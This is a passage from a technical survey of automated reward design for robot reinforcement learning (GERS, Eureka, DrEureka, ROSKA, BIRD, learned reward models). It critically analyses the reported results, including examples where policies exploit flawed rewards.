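Saxena, Gaur and Aggarwal (2026), in *Hypergradient-based Bilevel Reinforcement Learning with Improved Sample Complexity*, avoid the Hessian altogether. They add a bonus for randomness to the training objective, which gives the best policy a known form. It chooses each action with probability proportional to exp(Q/τ), where Q is the return to expect after that action and τ controls how random the policy is. The derivative then comes straight from this formula. If the reward is a weighted sum of components, and C_i(s, a) is the discounted total of component i that the robot can expect after action a in state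 s, then

d log π(a|s) / dw_i = (C_i(s, a) − average of C_i over actions) / τ

Raising a component's weight therefore makes an action more likely if that action leads to more of the component than average. If τ is 1 and two equally likely actions lead to totals of 3 and 1, raising the weight by 0.1 changes their probabilities to about 55% and 45%.

The formula is exact only if the policy network can represent the ideal policy, and Saxena and colleagues bound the error when it can't. They prove that halving the remaining error takes about four times as much data, compared with eight times for the best earlier method. This reduces the data the search needs, but doesn't affect whether the resulting reward works in other conditions.

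### Looking one update ahead

A cheaper approach is to update the reward while the policy is still learning. Zheng, Oh and Singh (2018), in *On Learning Intrinsic Rewards for Policy Gradient Methods*, consider only how the reward affects the next policy update. With a step size of α, the update and its derivative are

θ′ = θ + α · ∂J/∂θ, and so dθ′/dν = α · J_θν

This needs no Hessian and no finished training run. The outer gradient is dF/dθ′ multiplied by α · J_θν.

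The one-step gradient can point the wrong way. In the walking example, suppose the robot is standing still, α is 0.1 and ν is 5, which is too high.

| Method | Speed it considers | Outer gradient | Change to ν |
|---|---|---|---|
| Implicit derivative | 5, after full training | 3 − 5 = −2 | Lower it |
| One-step derivative | 0.5, after one update | 0.1 × (3 − 0.5) = 0.25 | Raise it |

While the robot is still too slow, the one-step method raises the weight even though it is already too high. Once the robot's speed passes 3, the method lowers the weight again, and with small enough steps both ν and θ settle at 3. In a harder problem, though, a reward that helps with the next update may not lead to the best final policy. Gupta and colleagues criticise methods that look only one or a few updates ahead for this reason.

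Zheng and colleagues add the output of an adjustable neural network to the task's own reward. They train the policy on the sum, then adjust the network in the direction that should raise the task reward alone. To save data, they reuse the episode that trained the policy and reweight each action by how likely the updated policy is to choose it.

The method beat A2C on all 15 Atari games, and by more than 10% on nine. However, the paper reports the best of 24 settings for each game and left A2C at its defaults, so some of the improvement may come from tuning. A second set of experiments, without tuning for each task, used five simulated robots that received their task reward only every 20 steps. The method did better than PPO on four robots and worse on the four-legged Ant. In three of the five tasks, policies trained on the learned reward alone did about as well as policies trained on the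 sum of the learned and task rewards, so the network had learned much of what those tasks required.

These experiments measure how well the agent learns one task. The outer score comes from the same environment, and even the same episodes, as the policy's training data.

### Training a thousand policies

Gradient methods need detailed records of what the policy did and what reward it received. If the designer has only one score for each trained policy, the outer level can instead propose several rewards, compare the scores of the policies they produce, and use the results to propose better rewards. In the simplest case, each proposal is a new set of values for the reward's weights, but it can also be new reward code written by a language model.

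In *Learning Navigation Behaviors End-to-End with AutoRL* (2018), Chiang, Faust and colleagues used this approach for a wheeled robot. They trained 1,000 policies, 100 at a time, and each took about 12 hours. A search program first chose the reward weights that led to the most success at the task, then chose the sizes of the neural networks. They trained every policy in one simulated building, 23 metres by 18, then tested the best ones in three other simulated buildings, about 7 to 30 times larger.

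| Task and place | Hand-tuned | AutoRL |
|---|---|---|
| Reaching a point, training score | 0.54 | 0.90 |
| Reaching a point, success in new buildings | 86.5% | 89% |
| Following a path, training score | 0.26 | 0.56 |
| Following a path, success in new buildings | 88.3% | 98.7% |

For reaching a point, a lead of 36 percentage points in the training building shrank to 2.5 in the new ones. The figures are not strictly comparable, because the test episodes allowed more time. Success rates also understate the benefit, since the hand-tuned robot kept spinning round, took longer routes and coped worse with noise. But the example shows that a large improvement in the outer score can bring a much smaller one in new environments. The better network sizes may also explain part of the improvement.

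*Evolving Rewards to Automate Reinforcement Learning* (Faust, Francis and Mehta, 2019) applied the same idea to four simulated bodies, with distance travelled or height reached as the outer score. The humanoid trained with SAC travelled almost six times as far when the researchers searched for a reward as when they tuned the learner's settings. They measured every policy in its training environment and did not change the dynamics.

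The robot's behaviour in their experiments also depended heavily on the outer score. When the humanoid had to get up from the ground, a search using the benchmark's standard return as the outer score produced a robot that repeatedly jumped and fell. When the outer score was height, the robot rose steadily to just above a kneeling position.

### Scores from 25 other environments

Usaratniwart and colleagues take the outer score from environments where the policy doesn't train. Their method, Generalization via Evolutionary Reward Shaping (GERS), is for cases where a developer can record everything in one training environment but gets only a score from the others. For example, a customer might report how well a robot did without sharing records from the site.

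GERS begins by training a policy with PPO for 30 million steps on the original reward. The shaped reward then adds a linear term,

r̂(s, a) = r(s, a) + ν · φ(s, a)

where φ(s, a) lists the state and action values after rescaling, and each number in ν lies between −5 and 5. The outer level uses CMA-ES, an evolution strategy that draws candidates from a bell-shaped distribution, then shifts and reshapes the distribution towards the candidates that scored best. Each generation has four steps:

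1. CMA-ES draws 60 candidate values of ν.
2. For each candidate, PPO continues training from the current policy for 81,920 steps, always in the one training environment.
3. Each of the 60 policies runs four times in each of 25 validation environments, which return only the total of the original reward.
4. CMA-ES updates its distribution using the 60 average scores, and the best policy becomes the starting point for the next generation.

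The search lasts up to 100 generations. To create the validation environments, the researchers multiplied two physical settings of the training environment by factors between 0.1 and 3. These settings were body mass and floor friction for three of the robots, and mass and gravity for the pendulum.

The researchers then tested the final policy in 100 new environments. They compared it with plain PPO, which trained only in the original environment, and with domain randomisation, which trained in that environment and all 25 validation environments. The table gives average returns over five runs, with standard deviations.

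| Task | Plain PPO | Domain randomisation | GERS |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inverted pendulum | 527 ± 83 | 907 ± 39 | 927 ± 49 |
| Hopper | 622 ± 125 | 1,260 ± 298 | 1,674 ± 177 |
| Half-Cheetah | 2,563 ± 1,462 | 4,956 ± 1,759 | 3,992 ± 619 |
| Ant | 2,155 ± 456 | 2,741 ± 511 | 2,566 ± 373 |

GERS averaged higher than plain PPO on all four tasks and higher than domain randomisation on two, even though its policies trained only in the original environment.

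No difference was statistically significant after the researchers corrected for making eight comparisons, but none could have been with only five runs per method. The lowest p-value their test can give is 2/252, or 0.0079, when every run of one method beats every run of the other, and the corrected threshold was 0.00625. GERS got 0.0079 against plain PPO on the pendulum and Hopper, so all five of its runs beat all five of PPO's. Against domain randomisation on Half-Cheetah and Ant, the p-values were 0.55 and 1, so those results don't show that either method was better.

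### How far outside training the tests went

The researchers drew new test environments from the same range as the validation environments, with the mass and friction multipliers both between 0.1 and 3. The main results therefore show that the policy works in new combinations of mass and friction within the range already used to guide the search.

The policies were also tested with multipliers up to 4.5. Returns stayed high on most tasks when only one of the two settings exceeded 3, but performance dropped sharply when both did. A robot that can cope with either a heavy load or an unusually rough floor alone may still fail when it faces both.

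The search was also expensive. If it runs for all 100 generations, training takes

100 × 60 × 81,920 ≈ 490 million steps

on top of the initial 30 million. Plain PPO used 30 million steps and domain randomisation used 50 million. Extra training on the original reward probably wouldn't have closed the gap, since plain PPO had already levelled off, but a search this long gives GERS many more chances to find a good policy.

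Validation also takes 600,000 episodes. That is practical in a simulator, but at 20 seconds per episode, one physical robot would have to run continuously for about 139 days. Customers who return only scores would still have to run a very large number of trials.

### Better rewards or the best of many policies

GERS could improve generalisation without finding a better reward. Training is partly random, so 60 policies trained on the same reward would differ in how well they handle a heavy body or a slippery floor. If their validation scores had a standard deviation of 50 points, the best would typically beat the average by about 115. Some of that lead would come from luck in the scoring and some from the policy being better, and the next generation starts from that policy. After 100 generations, the search might produce a robust policy even if ν had no effect.

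Usaratniwart and colleagues acknowledge this and suggest a control in which the same search runs with the original reward throughout. If the control did as well as GERS, selection would explain the result. Another useful test would be to train new policies from scratch on the final reward, as Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues did with their repaired rewards. Success would show that the benefit lies in the reward itself and that a designer could reuse it.

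The search's result is open to some doubt because the CMA-ES distribution stayed wide, when it should narrow as it approaches the best ν. The researchers attribute this to the short inner training runs, which leave policies only partly adapted to their new reward and make the ranking unreliable. Longer runs would make the ranking more accurate but might overfit the policies to the training environment.

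GERS alternates small changes to the reward with short periods of training, so it doesn't compute θ*(ν), the policy that a reward produces when training is complete. The final policy has learned under a long series of different rewards, and training with only the last one might not produce the same behaviour.

The form of the shaping term also limits what the reward can express. A linear term can favour pushing a joint in one direction but, unlike a squared torque penalty, it can't penalise effort in both directions.

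### Where the outer score comes from

An example shows why the choice of outer environment matters. Suppose a robot trains on a dry floor and can walk with long or short strides. Long strides are faster but make the robot slip on a wet floor. The reward is the robot's task score, minus a penalty ν if it takes long strides.

| Gait | Task score on the dry training floor | Average task score on dry and wet floors |
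|---|---|---|
| Long strides | 10 | 5 |
| Short strides | 8 | 7.5 |

In training, long strides earn 10 − ν and short strides earn 8, so the robot learns short strides if ν is above 2. The search will choose a ν below 2 if the outer score comes from the dry floor alone, and above 2 if it comes from both floors. The robot trains on the dry floor in either case, so the search favours the safer gait only when the outer score includes the other floor.

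Using an outer score from the training environment can even make generalisation worse. With a poorly tuned reward, a learner might settle on short strides because it never discovers long ones. A better reward search would find shaping that reliably teaches long strides, raising the score on the dry floor from 8 to 10 but lowering the average over both floors from 7.5 to 5. None of the experiments in this section demonstrates this harm. In Chiang and colleagues' tests in new buildings, for instance, the advantage shrank but didn't reverse.

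Some rewards tuned in one environment also work in another. Sorg and colleagues tuned a reward in a small world with a dark room where the agent couldn't tell its exact position, then used it in a world where a strong fan blew the agent off course. With this reward, the agent ate 0.078 worms per step in the windy world, compared with 0.081 for a reward tuned there and 0.034 for the true objective alone. The reward penalised entering places where the agent's predictions were often wrong, and in both worlds the best plan was to go round such a place. The search didn't select for generalisation, but the designers had chosen a feature that was useful in both worlds.

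Singh and colleagues defined the optimal reward as the one with the best average result over a distribution of environments. In Hungry Thirsty, the reward could capture that thirst prevents eating, which was true in every life, but not the position of the water, which changed. GERS restores variation between environments to the outer level, where the reward is chosen, but still trains in a single environment.

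Choosing a reward this way can also overfit to the validation environments. GERS compares up to 6,000 policies on the same 25 environments, so some could be chosen because they suit those 25 rather than because they generalise. To reduce this risk, the researchers changed the starting positions in every generation, and test scores rose along with validation scores.

The designer still has to decide what varies across the validation environments and what to measure. If none of them contains a wet floor, the outer score can't favour a reward that makes the robot careful on wet floors. The score must also reflect the true objective. GERS uses the original reward as the score, which is reasonable on benchmarks where that reward defines the task. But if the outer score were the early ORBIT height penalty, adding platforms to the validation set would favour rewards that make the robot squat. For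 a walking robot, the share of trials in which it covers its 10 metres would be a safer score.

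## Language models that rewrite reward code after training runs

AutoRL and GERS search over the numbers in a reward, while the designer chooses the form of its terms. A language model can also rewrite the formula, for instance by adding a term for foot height or replacing a squared penalty with an exponential one. Since 2023, several teams have used language models to propose the rewards in the outer search. They still train the policies with reinforcement learning and usually use a task score to choose the best reward.

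### Eureka

Ma, Liang and colleagues (2023), in *Eureka*, gave the language model GPT-4 a description of a task and the source code of the simulated environment, without its reward function. The code shows which quantities a reward can use, such as joint angles or the position of an object. Each round of the search has four steps:

1. GPT-4 writes 16 reward functions as Python code.
2. PPO trains a policy from scratch under each reward that runs without errors.
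3. The program scores each policy on the true objective and picks the reward whose policy did best.
4. GPT-4 receives the code of that reward with a summary of its training run, and the next round begins.

A search lasts five rounds, so it trains up to 80 policies. The researchers ran five searches for each task.

The summary lists the value of every reward component, and the task score, at several points during training. A final score alone would show that a reward had failed but not which part to change. If one component stayed flat, GPT-4 can rescale it, rewrite it or drop it. Ma and colleagues chose this feedback partly because a reward's success depends on the learner, as Booth and colleagues had found. But every revision is based on training with the same version of PPO, so the final reward is still fitted to one learner.

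Eureka's rewards matched or beat those written by the benchmarks' designers on 24 of 29 simulated tasks, which covered ten different robots. The PPO settings favoured the human rewards, since they had been chosen to suit them. However, Eureka benefited from selecting its rewards with the same task score and environments used for the comparison. The results show that Eureka's search can replace human trial and error on a fixed task, but not whether its rewards still work when the task or the dynamics change.

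### Faults in the generated code

A generated reward can look more sensible than it is. Ma and colleagues print an example for turning an object in a robot hand. In the first version, one term was the distance between the object and the nearest fingertip, with a positive sign, so the hand earned more by keeping away from the object. A revision corrected this. Another revision added a term called an angular velocity penalty, which subtracts

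0.2 × exp(−5(ω − 0.5))

when the object rotates at ω radians per second and ω is above 0.5. The penalty is 0.12 at 0.6 radians per second but only 0.001 at 1.5, so it hardly discourages fast spinning at all. The search can keep such a term because it judges a reward only by the score of the resulting policy, and a faulty term may do no harm in the training task.

Other faults do prevent learning. *Causal Reward World Models* (Yang, Tong and colleagues, 2026) examined the rewards that Eureka generated for 20 tasks with simulated robot hands. For 21.2% of them, the reward and the success rate both stayed near zero throughout training, so the learner had no useful signal. For 10.4%, the policy earned a high reward but failed the task.

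They give an example of each. For lifting a pot, a language model included the pot's upward speed in the reward. Although this term seems relevant, it mostly added noise because the speed fluctuates so much while the hands are in contact with the pot. For opening a pair of scissors, the reward included a term for the scissors being open. The policy learned to hold them slightly open and collect the reward at every step, much as the agent in Hungry Thirsty could collect reward by standing at the water.

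These percentages describe the rewards that the search generates, and the search can then discard many of the bad ones. A policy that games its reward gets a low task score, so the search is unlikely to pick that reward as the best of the round. But this filter works only if the task score measures the task well, and the search has to complete a training run with each reward before discarding it.

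Later rounds can also reduce performance. In *Uncertainty-aware Reward Design Process*, Yang, Zhou and colleagues (2025) ran Eureka on a standard set of robot tasks and found that performance fell during the search in 23% of cases. In three quarters of those cases, the language model had changed only the weights of the reward components. On a humanoid task, it kept returning to the same few sets of weights.

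Their method, URDP, therefore has a language model write the reward's components and uses Bayesian optimisation to set the weights. Bayesian optimisation fits a curve to the scores measured so far and uses it to choose which values to try next. With the same number of training runs, URDP's rewards led to an average success rate of 67.5% on the robot-hand tasks, compared with 46.6% for Eureka's. On six tasks for other robots, the figures were 79.2% and 44.9%. In the later count of failures, by a team with some of the same members, 12.6% of URDP's rewards gave no useful signal and 4.7% were gamed, about half of Eureka's rates. Both methods tune and test each reward on the same task, so URDP's better weights may still suit only that task and learner.

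### Using the trained policy to choose the physics

A search that selects only for high scores in simulation can produce policies that are unsuitable for a real robot. Ma, Liang and colleagues (2024), in *DrEureka*, point out that a simulated robot can often score higher by overworking its motors, so the search tends to favour reward functions without a torque penalty. They prompted the language model to include terms that keep the motion stable and smooth. A designer who added such terms after the search would have to balance their weights by hand.

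DrEureka first runs Eureka's search with this instruction to produce a reward and an initial policy. It then uses that policy to decide how widely to vary the simulator's physics in domain randomisation. For each physical setting, such as friction or mass, it tries values of very different sizes while leaving everything else at its default. It runs the policy at each value without further training and checks whether it still succeeds. The lowest and highest values at which the policy succeeds become the limits for that setting.

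If the program tries friction values of 0.01, 0.1, 0.5, 1, 2, 5 and 10, and the policy walks successfully only at 0.5, 1, 2 and 5, the limits are 0.5 and 5. The language model receives the limits for every setting, chooses which settings to randomise, and picks a range within the limits for each. It might choose 0.5 to 2 for friction, because few floors are grippier than that. Ma and colleagues found that this worked better than randomising over the full range between the limits, which can be too wide for the policy to learn well. The language model proposes several sets of ranges, and PPO trains a new policy on each with the reward unchanged.

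In this method, feedback from the trained policy changes the physics but not the reward. The feedback also measures which conditions the first policy can handle, and these may differ from the conditions the robot will encounter. If the real floor has a friction of 0.3 and the first policy slips there, the limits exclude the condition that the final policy needs to practise. Because the program changes one setting at a time, it never checks whether the policy can handle a heavy body on a slippery floor, the kind of combination on which GERS's policies failed outside their range.

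DrEureka has evidence from physical robots, which most of these methods lack. On a Unitree Go1, its policies walked 34% faster and 20% further than policies trained with a human-designed reward and human-designed physics ranges, averaged over several real terrains. On a robot hand, its best policy turned a cube almost four times as often in a fixed time as the human-designed baseline. The hand result somewhat favours DrEureka because it comes from the best of several policies tested on the real robot. The main comparisons also change the reward and the physics ranges together, so they don't show how much each contributed.

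The researchers also tried a task with no human design to start from, in which the Go1 had to balance and walk on a yoga ball. After training in simulation, the real robot stayed on the ball for minutes at a time, indoors and outdoors. This is good evidence that the whole procedure can produce policies that work outside the simulator, on a task very sensitive to errors in the simulated physics.

### Carrying the policy forward with ROSKA

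Eureka and DrEureka both search for one reward that works throughout training. Huang, Chang and colleagues (2024), in *Efficient Language-instructed Skill Acquisition via Reward-Policy Co-Evolution*, argue that this is too much to expect of one reward, because the same formula has to help both a humanoid that falls at every attempt and one that already runs well but needs to run faster. The simulated car at the road junction had a similar problem, because no single collision penalty suited both its early and late policies. Training every candidate from scratch also means that each new policy has to relearn the basics.

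ROSKA alternates between improving the reward and improving the policy, an approach called reward-policy co-evolution. In each of five rounds, the language model GPT-4o writes six rewards based on the best one so far. After the first round, ROSKA uses each new reward to train a policy that starts partly from the best previous policy.

Copying the old policy exactly can cause trouble. A network that has trained for a long time may adapt slowly, and the new reward may call for different behaviour. ROSKA therefore blends the old parameters with random ones:

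θ = αθ_best + (1 − α)θ_random

Setting α = 1 gives an ordinary warm start, and α = 0 gives training from scratch. If a parameter is 0.8 in the best policy and −0.2 in the random one, α = 0.7 gives it a starting value of 0.7 × 0.8 + 0.3 × (−0.2) = 0.5.

The best α depends on the reward, so ROSKA searches for it separately for each one. It tries 12 values and trains each blend for only 200 epochs, where an epoch is one cycle of collecting experience and updating the policy. The first six values are evenly spaced from 0 to 1. Bayesian optimisation then picks the other six, each time choosing the α with the largest expected improvement over the best score so far. Short runs are usually enough because the better blends tend to score higher early in training.

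The best blend for each of the six rewards then trains for another 300 epochs, and the best of these six policies trains for 2,500 more. If that policy beats the best one from earlier rounds, it and its reward become the new starting point. Otherwise, GPT-4o writes more rewards from the old starting point.

The comparison between ROSKA and Eureka used the same number of rewards for each. Eureka trained 30 policies for 3,000 epochs each, or 90,000 in total. ROSKA used 5,500 epochs in the first round and 18,700 in each of the other four, or 80,300 in total, 89% of Eureka's total. The search for α took 57,600 of ROSKA's epochs. The table gives the highest task scores reached during training, averaged over repeated runs.

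| Task | Human reward | Eureka | ROSKA | ROSKA compared with Eureka |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ant (running) | 10.35 | 10.25 | 12.07 | +18% |
| Humanoid (running) | 6.93 | 7.24 | 9.10 | +26% |
| ShadowHand (turning an object) | 6.00 | 9.56 | 24.34 | +155% |
| AllegroHand (turning an object) | 11.57 | 14.60 | 23.22 | +59% |
| FrankaCabinet (opening a cabinet) | 0.10 | 0.31 | 0.85 | +174% |
| ShadowHand, palm down | 14.86 | 8.35 | 21.82 | +161% |

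The paper's text reports larger gains for AllegroHand and the palm-down task, but those figures match the results of a more compute-intensive version of ROSKA that tried evenly spaced values of α.

All these scores measure success in the training simulator. Huang and colleagues didn't change the dynamics, move the policies to another simulator or run them on a physical robot, so the results show faster learning of a fixed task but don't show better generalisation.

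Co-evolution may make the final reward harder to reuse. That reward only had to improve a policy that had already learned under earlier rewards, so it might not be able to train a policy from scratch. If the robot later gets new legs, the team may have to repeat the whole sequence of rewards. DrEureka trains a new policy from scratch for every set of physics ranges, so its reward must work on untrained policies.

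The rewards may also suit only the task at hand. The researchers print an example of a best reward for a hand that turns an object. It includes a term, labelled as a penalty on angular velocity ω, that subtracts 2 × exp(−ω/0.1). The term subtracts 2 per step when the object is still, but only about 0.01 when it turns at 0.5 radians per second. This might help the hand learn to turn things, but it would be a poor reward for a hand that has to hold a cup steady.

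### Better rewards or longer training

ROSKA used fewer epochs in total than Eureka but concentrated them on fewer policies. Each Eureka policy trained for 3,000 epochs. A ROSKA policy that improved in every round could accumulate 15,000 epochs over five rounds of 3,000, although the blending discards some of that learning. Results for two versions of ROSKA that use less compute allow scores to be compared with the length of this training.

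| Version | Total epochs | Most epochs behind the final policy | Humanoid | ShadowHand |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Eureka | 90,000 | 3,000 | 7.2 | 9.6 |
| ROSKA, smallest budget | 50,400 | 7,000 | 7.2 | 13.7 |
| ROSKA, medium budget | 66,800 | 9,000 | 7.1 | 14.4 |
| ROSKA, full budget | 80,300 | 15,000 | 9.1 | 24.3 |

ROSKA's medium and full versions spend the same effort on finding α in each round. The full version trains every candidate for 300 more epochs before choosing between them, then trains the winner for 2,500 epochs instead of 1,300. It scores 24.3 on ShadowHand, compared with 14.4 for the medium version. Much of ROSKA's advantage on this task may therefore come from training one policy for longer. A fair test would be to train a policy for 15,000 epochs on a single good Eureka reward, but the paper's ablations don't include this.

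They did compare different fixed values of α. The row for α = 0 repeats the Eureka scores.

| Share of the old policy kept | Ant | Humanoid | ShadowHand |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 10.25 ± 1.31 | 7.24 ± 0.64 | 9.56 ± 2.17 |
| Half | 11.00 ± 0.71 | 8.13 ± 1.47 | 15.90 ± 2.25 |
| All | 11.06 ± 1.13 | 6.24 ± 3.76 | 21.58 ± 5.10 |
| Chosen by the search | 12.07 ± 0.60 | 9.10 ± 1.06 | 24.34 ± 2.84 |

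Keeping the whole policy gave ShadowHand most of its improvement but lowered the average score on Humanoid. Humanoid scores also varied far more than with training from scratch, with a standard deviation of 3.76 compared with 0.64, which suggests that a full warm start worked in some runs and failed badly in others. The researchers say that first-round rewards for Humanoid are sometimes all unusable, so one explanation is that some runs started from a bad policy that further training couldn't correct.

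Other teams have found smaller benefits from warm starts. Lee, Subramanian and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Design Agent for Reinforcement Learning*, added a full warm start to Eureka on two tasks, plugging in a charger and moving a package with a humanoid. The average success rate over three runs per task rose from 50% to 55%, which could be due to chance. *A Bird's-Eye View of Iterative Reward Design* tested warm starts on nine simpler tasks, with five runs per method on each task, and didn't find a clear benefit.

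These results are compatible with ROSKA's, because the tasks and learners differ. On ShadowHand, a policy trained for 3,000 epochs was still far from the best score, so continuing from it was clearly useful. A warm start helps less on a task the learner can master in one run. ROSKA's partial blend might also work better than a full copy, but neither of the other teams tested it.

### Six methods with the same training budget

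Papers on automated reward design are hard to compare because each uses its own tasks, language model and learner. *A Bird's-Eye View of Iterative Reward Design* presents a benchmark, BIRD, that allows their methods to be compared fairly. It includes versions of 14 published methods, including ROSKA and DrEureka, and its main comparison covers six: Eureka, REvolve, RF-Agent, R*, CARD and Reward Design Agent. The researchers tested these six on up to 21 simulated tasks, with Claude Opus 5 writing every reward. Each search for a reward trained 40 policies, except CARD's, which trained about a tenth as many.

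REvolve did best overall. It keeps several groups of rewards and combines good ones, whereas Eureka keeps only the best one. Only Reward Design Agent beat REvolve on the two humanoid tasks. None of the other methods was consistently better than the rest. CARD did worse, but by less than expected given its small budget.

The researchers then tested 30 design choices separately by adding them to Eureka, CARD and Reward Design Agent. Only four clearly helped:

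- using the version of the policy that earned the most from its own reward during training, rather than the last version
- giving the language model a summary of the feedback
- ranking rewards by task success
- letting the language model see the last four turns of its conversation.

More elaborate ideas, such as keeping a large population of rewards, mostly had small or uncertain effects.

BIRD also tested whether feedback from trained policies helps, or whether a language model could just write many rewards and keep the best. It compared writing 16 rewards in a single round with spreading the 16 over several rounds, on ten tasks for a simulated arm. The number of rounds made no difference on seven tasks. On three of the harder ones (opening a drawer, inserting a peg, and picking up and placing an object), the single round did worst. Feedback from policies therefore seems to help when the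 first rewards don't already solve the task.

Extra rounds brought diminishing gains. The researchers suggest this is because most generated rewards are weighted sums, and later rounds mainly adjust the weights. URDP's results point to the same weakness, since weights are the part of a reward that a language model adjusts least reliably.

### Better policies without a more accurate reward

The BIRD researchers tested whether a rising score meant that the search was gradually discovering what the task requires. They measured the EPIC distance between each round's best reward and the reference reward, a hand-written function that came with the environment and that the language model never saw. EPIC distance ignores differences in scale and potential-based shaping. A distance of 0 means that two rewards lead to the same best policies, and unrelated rewards are about 0.7 apart.

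On the arm tasks, the rewards generated by Eureka, CARD and Reward Design Agent started fairly close to the reference reward, at a distance of about 0.2, compared with 0.65 for random rewards. But across four methods and ten tasks, the distance fell significantly between the first and last rounds in only one of the 40 combinations and rose in ten. On four classic simulated robots, only CARD's rewards moved closer on average. A reward's closeness to the reference also had almost no rank correlation with how well the resulting policy performed.

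This fits the formal reward design problem, in which a good reward need not resemble the true objective. The reference reward is also an imperfect standard, because policies can exploit it.

The researchers calculated the distances using states that a competent policy visits, so the distances are weak evidence of how the rewards compare in other states. If a search improves the policy without making the reward more accurate, that improvement is no reason to expect the final reward to be right on a new floor or with a new object.

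### Behaviour that the score misses

A robot can score highly on a task while behaving in a way its designer would never accept. In a task set by Lee and colleagues, a simulated humanoid had to walk to a package, stand behind it, and push it to a target while staying in contact with it. The robot trained with Eureka's reward threw the package to the target instead. The throw still counted as a success, and the language model could not tell from the statistics on reward components that anything was wrong.

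Reward Design Agent uses a vision-language model, which takes images as well as text. The model splits the instruction into subtasks, examines videos of each trained policy, and gives each subtask a score from 0 to 1, with an explanation. In one round, the humanoid pushed the package by leaning its body against it, and the model detected that the robot's hands barely touched it. The revised reward multiplied the term for moving the package by the smaller of the two hands' contact values. If the contact values are 1 and 0, the robot gets nothing for moving the package, whereas multiplying by their average would give it half.

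On four humanoid tasks, another vision-language model rated how well each policy's behaviour matched the instruction. Reward Design Agent scored 0.70 out of 1 and Eureka scored 0.47, although Eureka completed the tasks more often, in 52% of attempts compared with 42%. On the charger and package tasks, adding video analysis raised the instruction-match score from 0.35 to 0.82, a far larger gain than the warm start gave. However, the model that rated the policies and the model that guided the search both came from OpenAI, so they may overlook the same faults.

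Videos can also fail to show how hard a robot is pressing. In one task from *A Bird's-Eye View of Iterative Reward Design*, a robot scratches an itch on a patient's arm. A policy from one of the automated methods earned at least 75% of the reference reward, which includes a term for contact force. Yet at one point the robot pressed on the simulated patient's arm with more than 3 kilonewtons, about the weight of 300 kilograms.

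To find out how common such problems were, two of the researchers rated videos of trained policies for whether the robot completed the task and whether it did so naturally. On the simple arm tasks, their completion ratings agreed well with the benchmark scores (rank correlation 0.78). Agreement was much weaker on the care tasks (0.36) and the humanoid tasks (0.26), where success depends on forces and speeds that are hard to see. Of 67 humanoid policies, nine earned more than 75% of the reference reward, and the raters judged all nine unnatural.

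The vision-language model was least reliable on the best policies. On a scale from 0 to 1, its ratings of high-scoring policies were off by about 0.42 on average, compared with about 0.23 for human ratings. A search that relies on such a model may therefore stop getting useful ratings just as the policies become good. Giving the model measurements of force and speed along with the video would help, but someone has to know in advance which measurements matter.

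These problems appeared in the training environment, so they are separate from a failure to generalise. But they limit what any test of generalisation can show. If the score doesn't count the force on the patient's arm, a policy that keeps its score on a new patient may also keep hurting people.

### Applying the search to new tasks

Every reward in BIRD's comparison was designed for one task and tested on it, but the researchers also tested whether a good search procedure carries over to other tasks. Starting from Reward Design Agent, they tried 24 combinations of design choices on four arm tasks and kept the best one. That combination also beat Reward Design Agent overall on the tasks they hadn't used for tuning. A second version, which ranked rewards by the reference reward instead of by video, did best. This shows that a reward design procedure can generalise across tasks, even if each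 reward it produces is specific to one.

Yang and colleagues went further and tried to reuse knowledge about the reward components. They trained policies on 14 of the 20 robot-hand tasks, varying the weights on the components, and recorded how each component affected success. From this they built a graph of which components influence the task score. For a new task, a language model receives the graph and leaves out any component that has no path to success, such as the speed of the pot. It then writes all its candidate rewards at once, with no revisions after training.

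On the six remaining tasks, policies trained on these rewards succeeded 85% of the time on average, comparable to URDP's rate after one to four rounds of revision. When the language model guessed the graph instead of receiving the one built from data, the success rate fell to 9%. On three tasks for single-arm robots in a different simulator, the method's success rates were 64%, 89% and 80%.

These tests change the task and the robot, which is more than tests of most of the other methods do. But in each case the language model wrote a new reward for the new task, and PPO or a similar algorithm trained a new policy on it. The tests therefore show that knowledge of which reward components matter can carry over, but not that a finished reward keeps working when the robot picks up a heavier load or moves to a slippery floor. Building the graph also takes many training runs, so it saves work only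 if a team has many related tasks.

Yang and colleagues also checked their rewards against recordings of people steering a physical robot through three tasks, with 25 successful and 25 failed attempts at each. When each successful attempt was paired with each failed one, the rewards scored the successful attempt higher in 96.5% of pairs, compared with 53.9% for rewards written without the graph and 50% for guessing. No policy was trained on the rewards in this test. A policy in training searches for whatever behaviour scores highest, and it may find some that no human operator produced, such as holding a pair of scissors slightly open.

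## Learned reward models, frozen or updated with the policy

A policy has more ways to score well without doing the task when the reward is a neural network than when it is a formula. A formula for torque or body height measures the same quantity in every state, but a reward model's score in an unfamiliar state depends on how the network generalises from its training examples. Researchers can freeze the reward model before policy training starts, or keep correcting it as the policy's behaviour changes.

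### Learning a reward from comparisons, videos or outcomes

In *Deep reinforcement learning from human preferences* (2017), Christiano and colleagues learned rewards from people's comparisons of short clips of behaviour. If R(A) is the total reward that the network gives clip A, the usual model of the person's choice is

P(A preferred to B) = exp(R(A)) / (exp(R(A)) + exp(R(B)))

If the network gives A a total of 2 and B a total of 1, it predicts that the person will choose A 73% of the time. *B-Pref* (2021), a benchmark for such methods, uses the standard training rule, which minimises the negative logarithm of the probability the network gave to the person's actual choice. Here the loss is 0.31 if the person chose A and 1.31 if they chose B.

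A reward model can also learn from unlabelled videos of people or robots doing a task. *PROGRESSOR* (Ayalew, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) labels each frame with its position in the video, so frame 30 of 100 gets 0.3. A network learns to predict this number from images of the start, the current view and the goal. It also estimates its uncertainty, and the reward is lower when the uncertainty is high. The labels assume that the demonstrator makes steady progress, which is reasonable for an expert but not for a robot that drops objects.

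Examples of success and failure are a third source of learned rewards. *SERL* (2024), a software package for training physical robots, includes a classifier that estimates the probability p that an image shows a completed task, and uses log p as the reward. The reward is −0.1 when p = 0.9 and −2.3 when p = 0.1.

### How a policy finds the model's errors

Suppose a robot arm has to put a block in a bowl, and a frozen model scores the final camera image. The model gives 0.2 for a miss and 0.8 for a block in the bowl. If the gripper covers the lens, it gives 1.0, because none of its training images showed a covered lens.

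At first the arm misses in 80% of attempts, succeeds in 18% and accidentally covers the camera in 2%. For simplicity, assume each policy update doubles a behaviour's probability for every 0.1 of score, then rescales the probabilities to add up to 100%.

| Policy updates | Misses | Block in bowl | Camera covered | Average score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 80% | 18% | 2% | 0.32 |
| 1 | 5% | 66% | 29% | 0.83 |
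| 2 | 0% | 36% | 64% | 0.93 |
| 3 | 0% | 12% | 88% | 0.98 |

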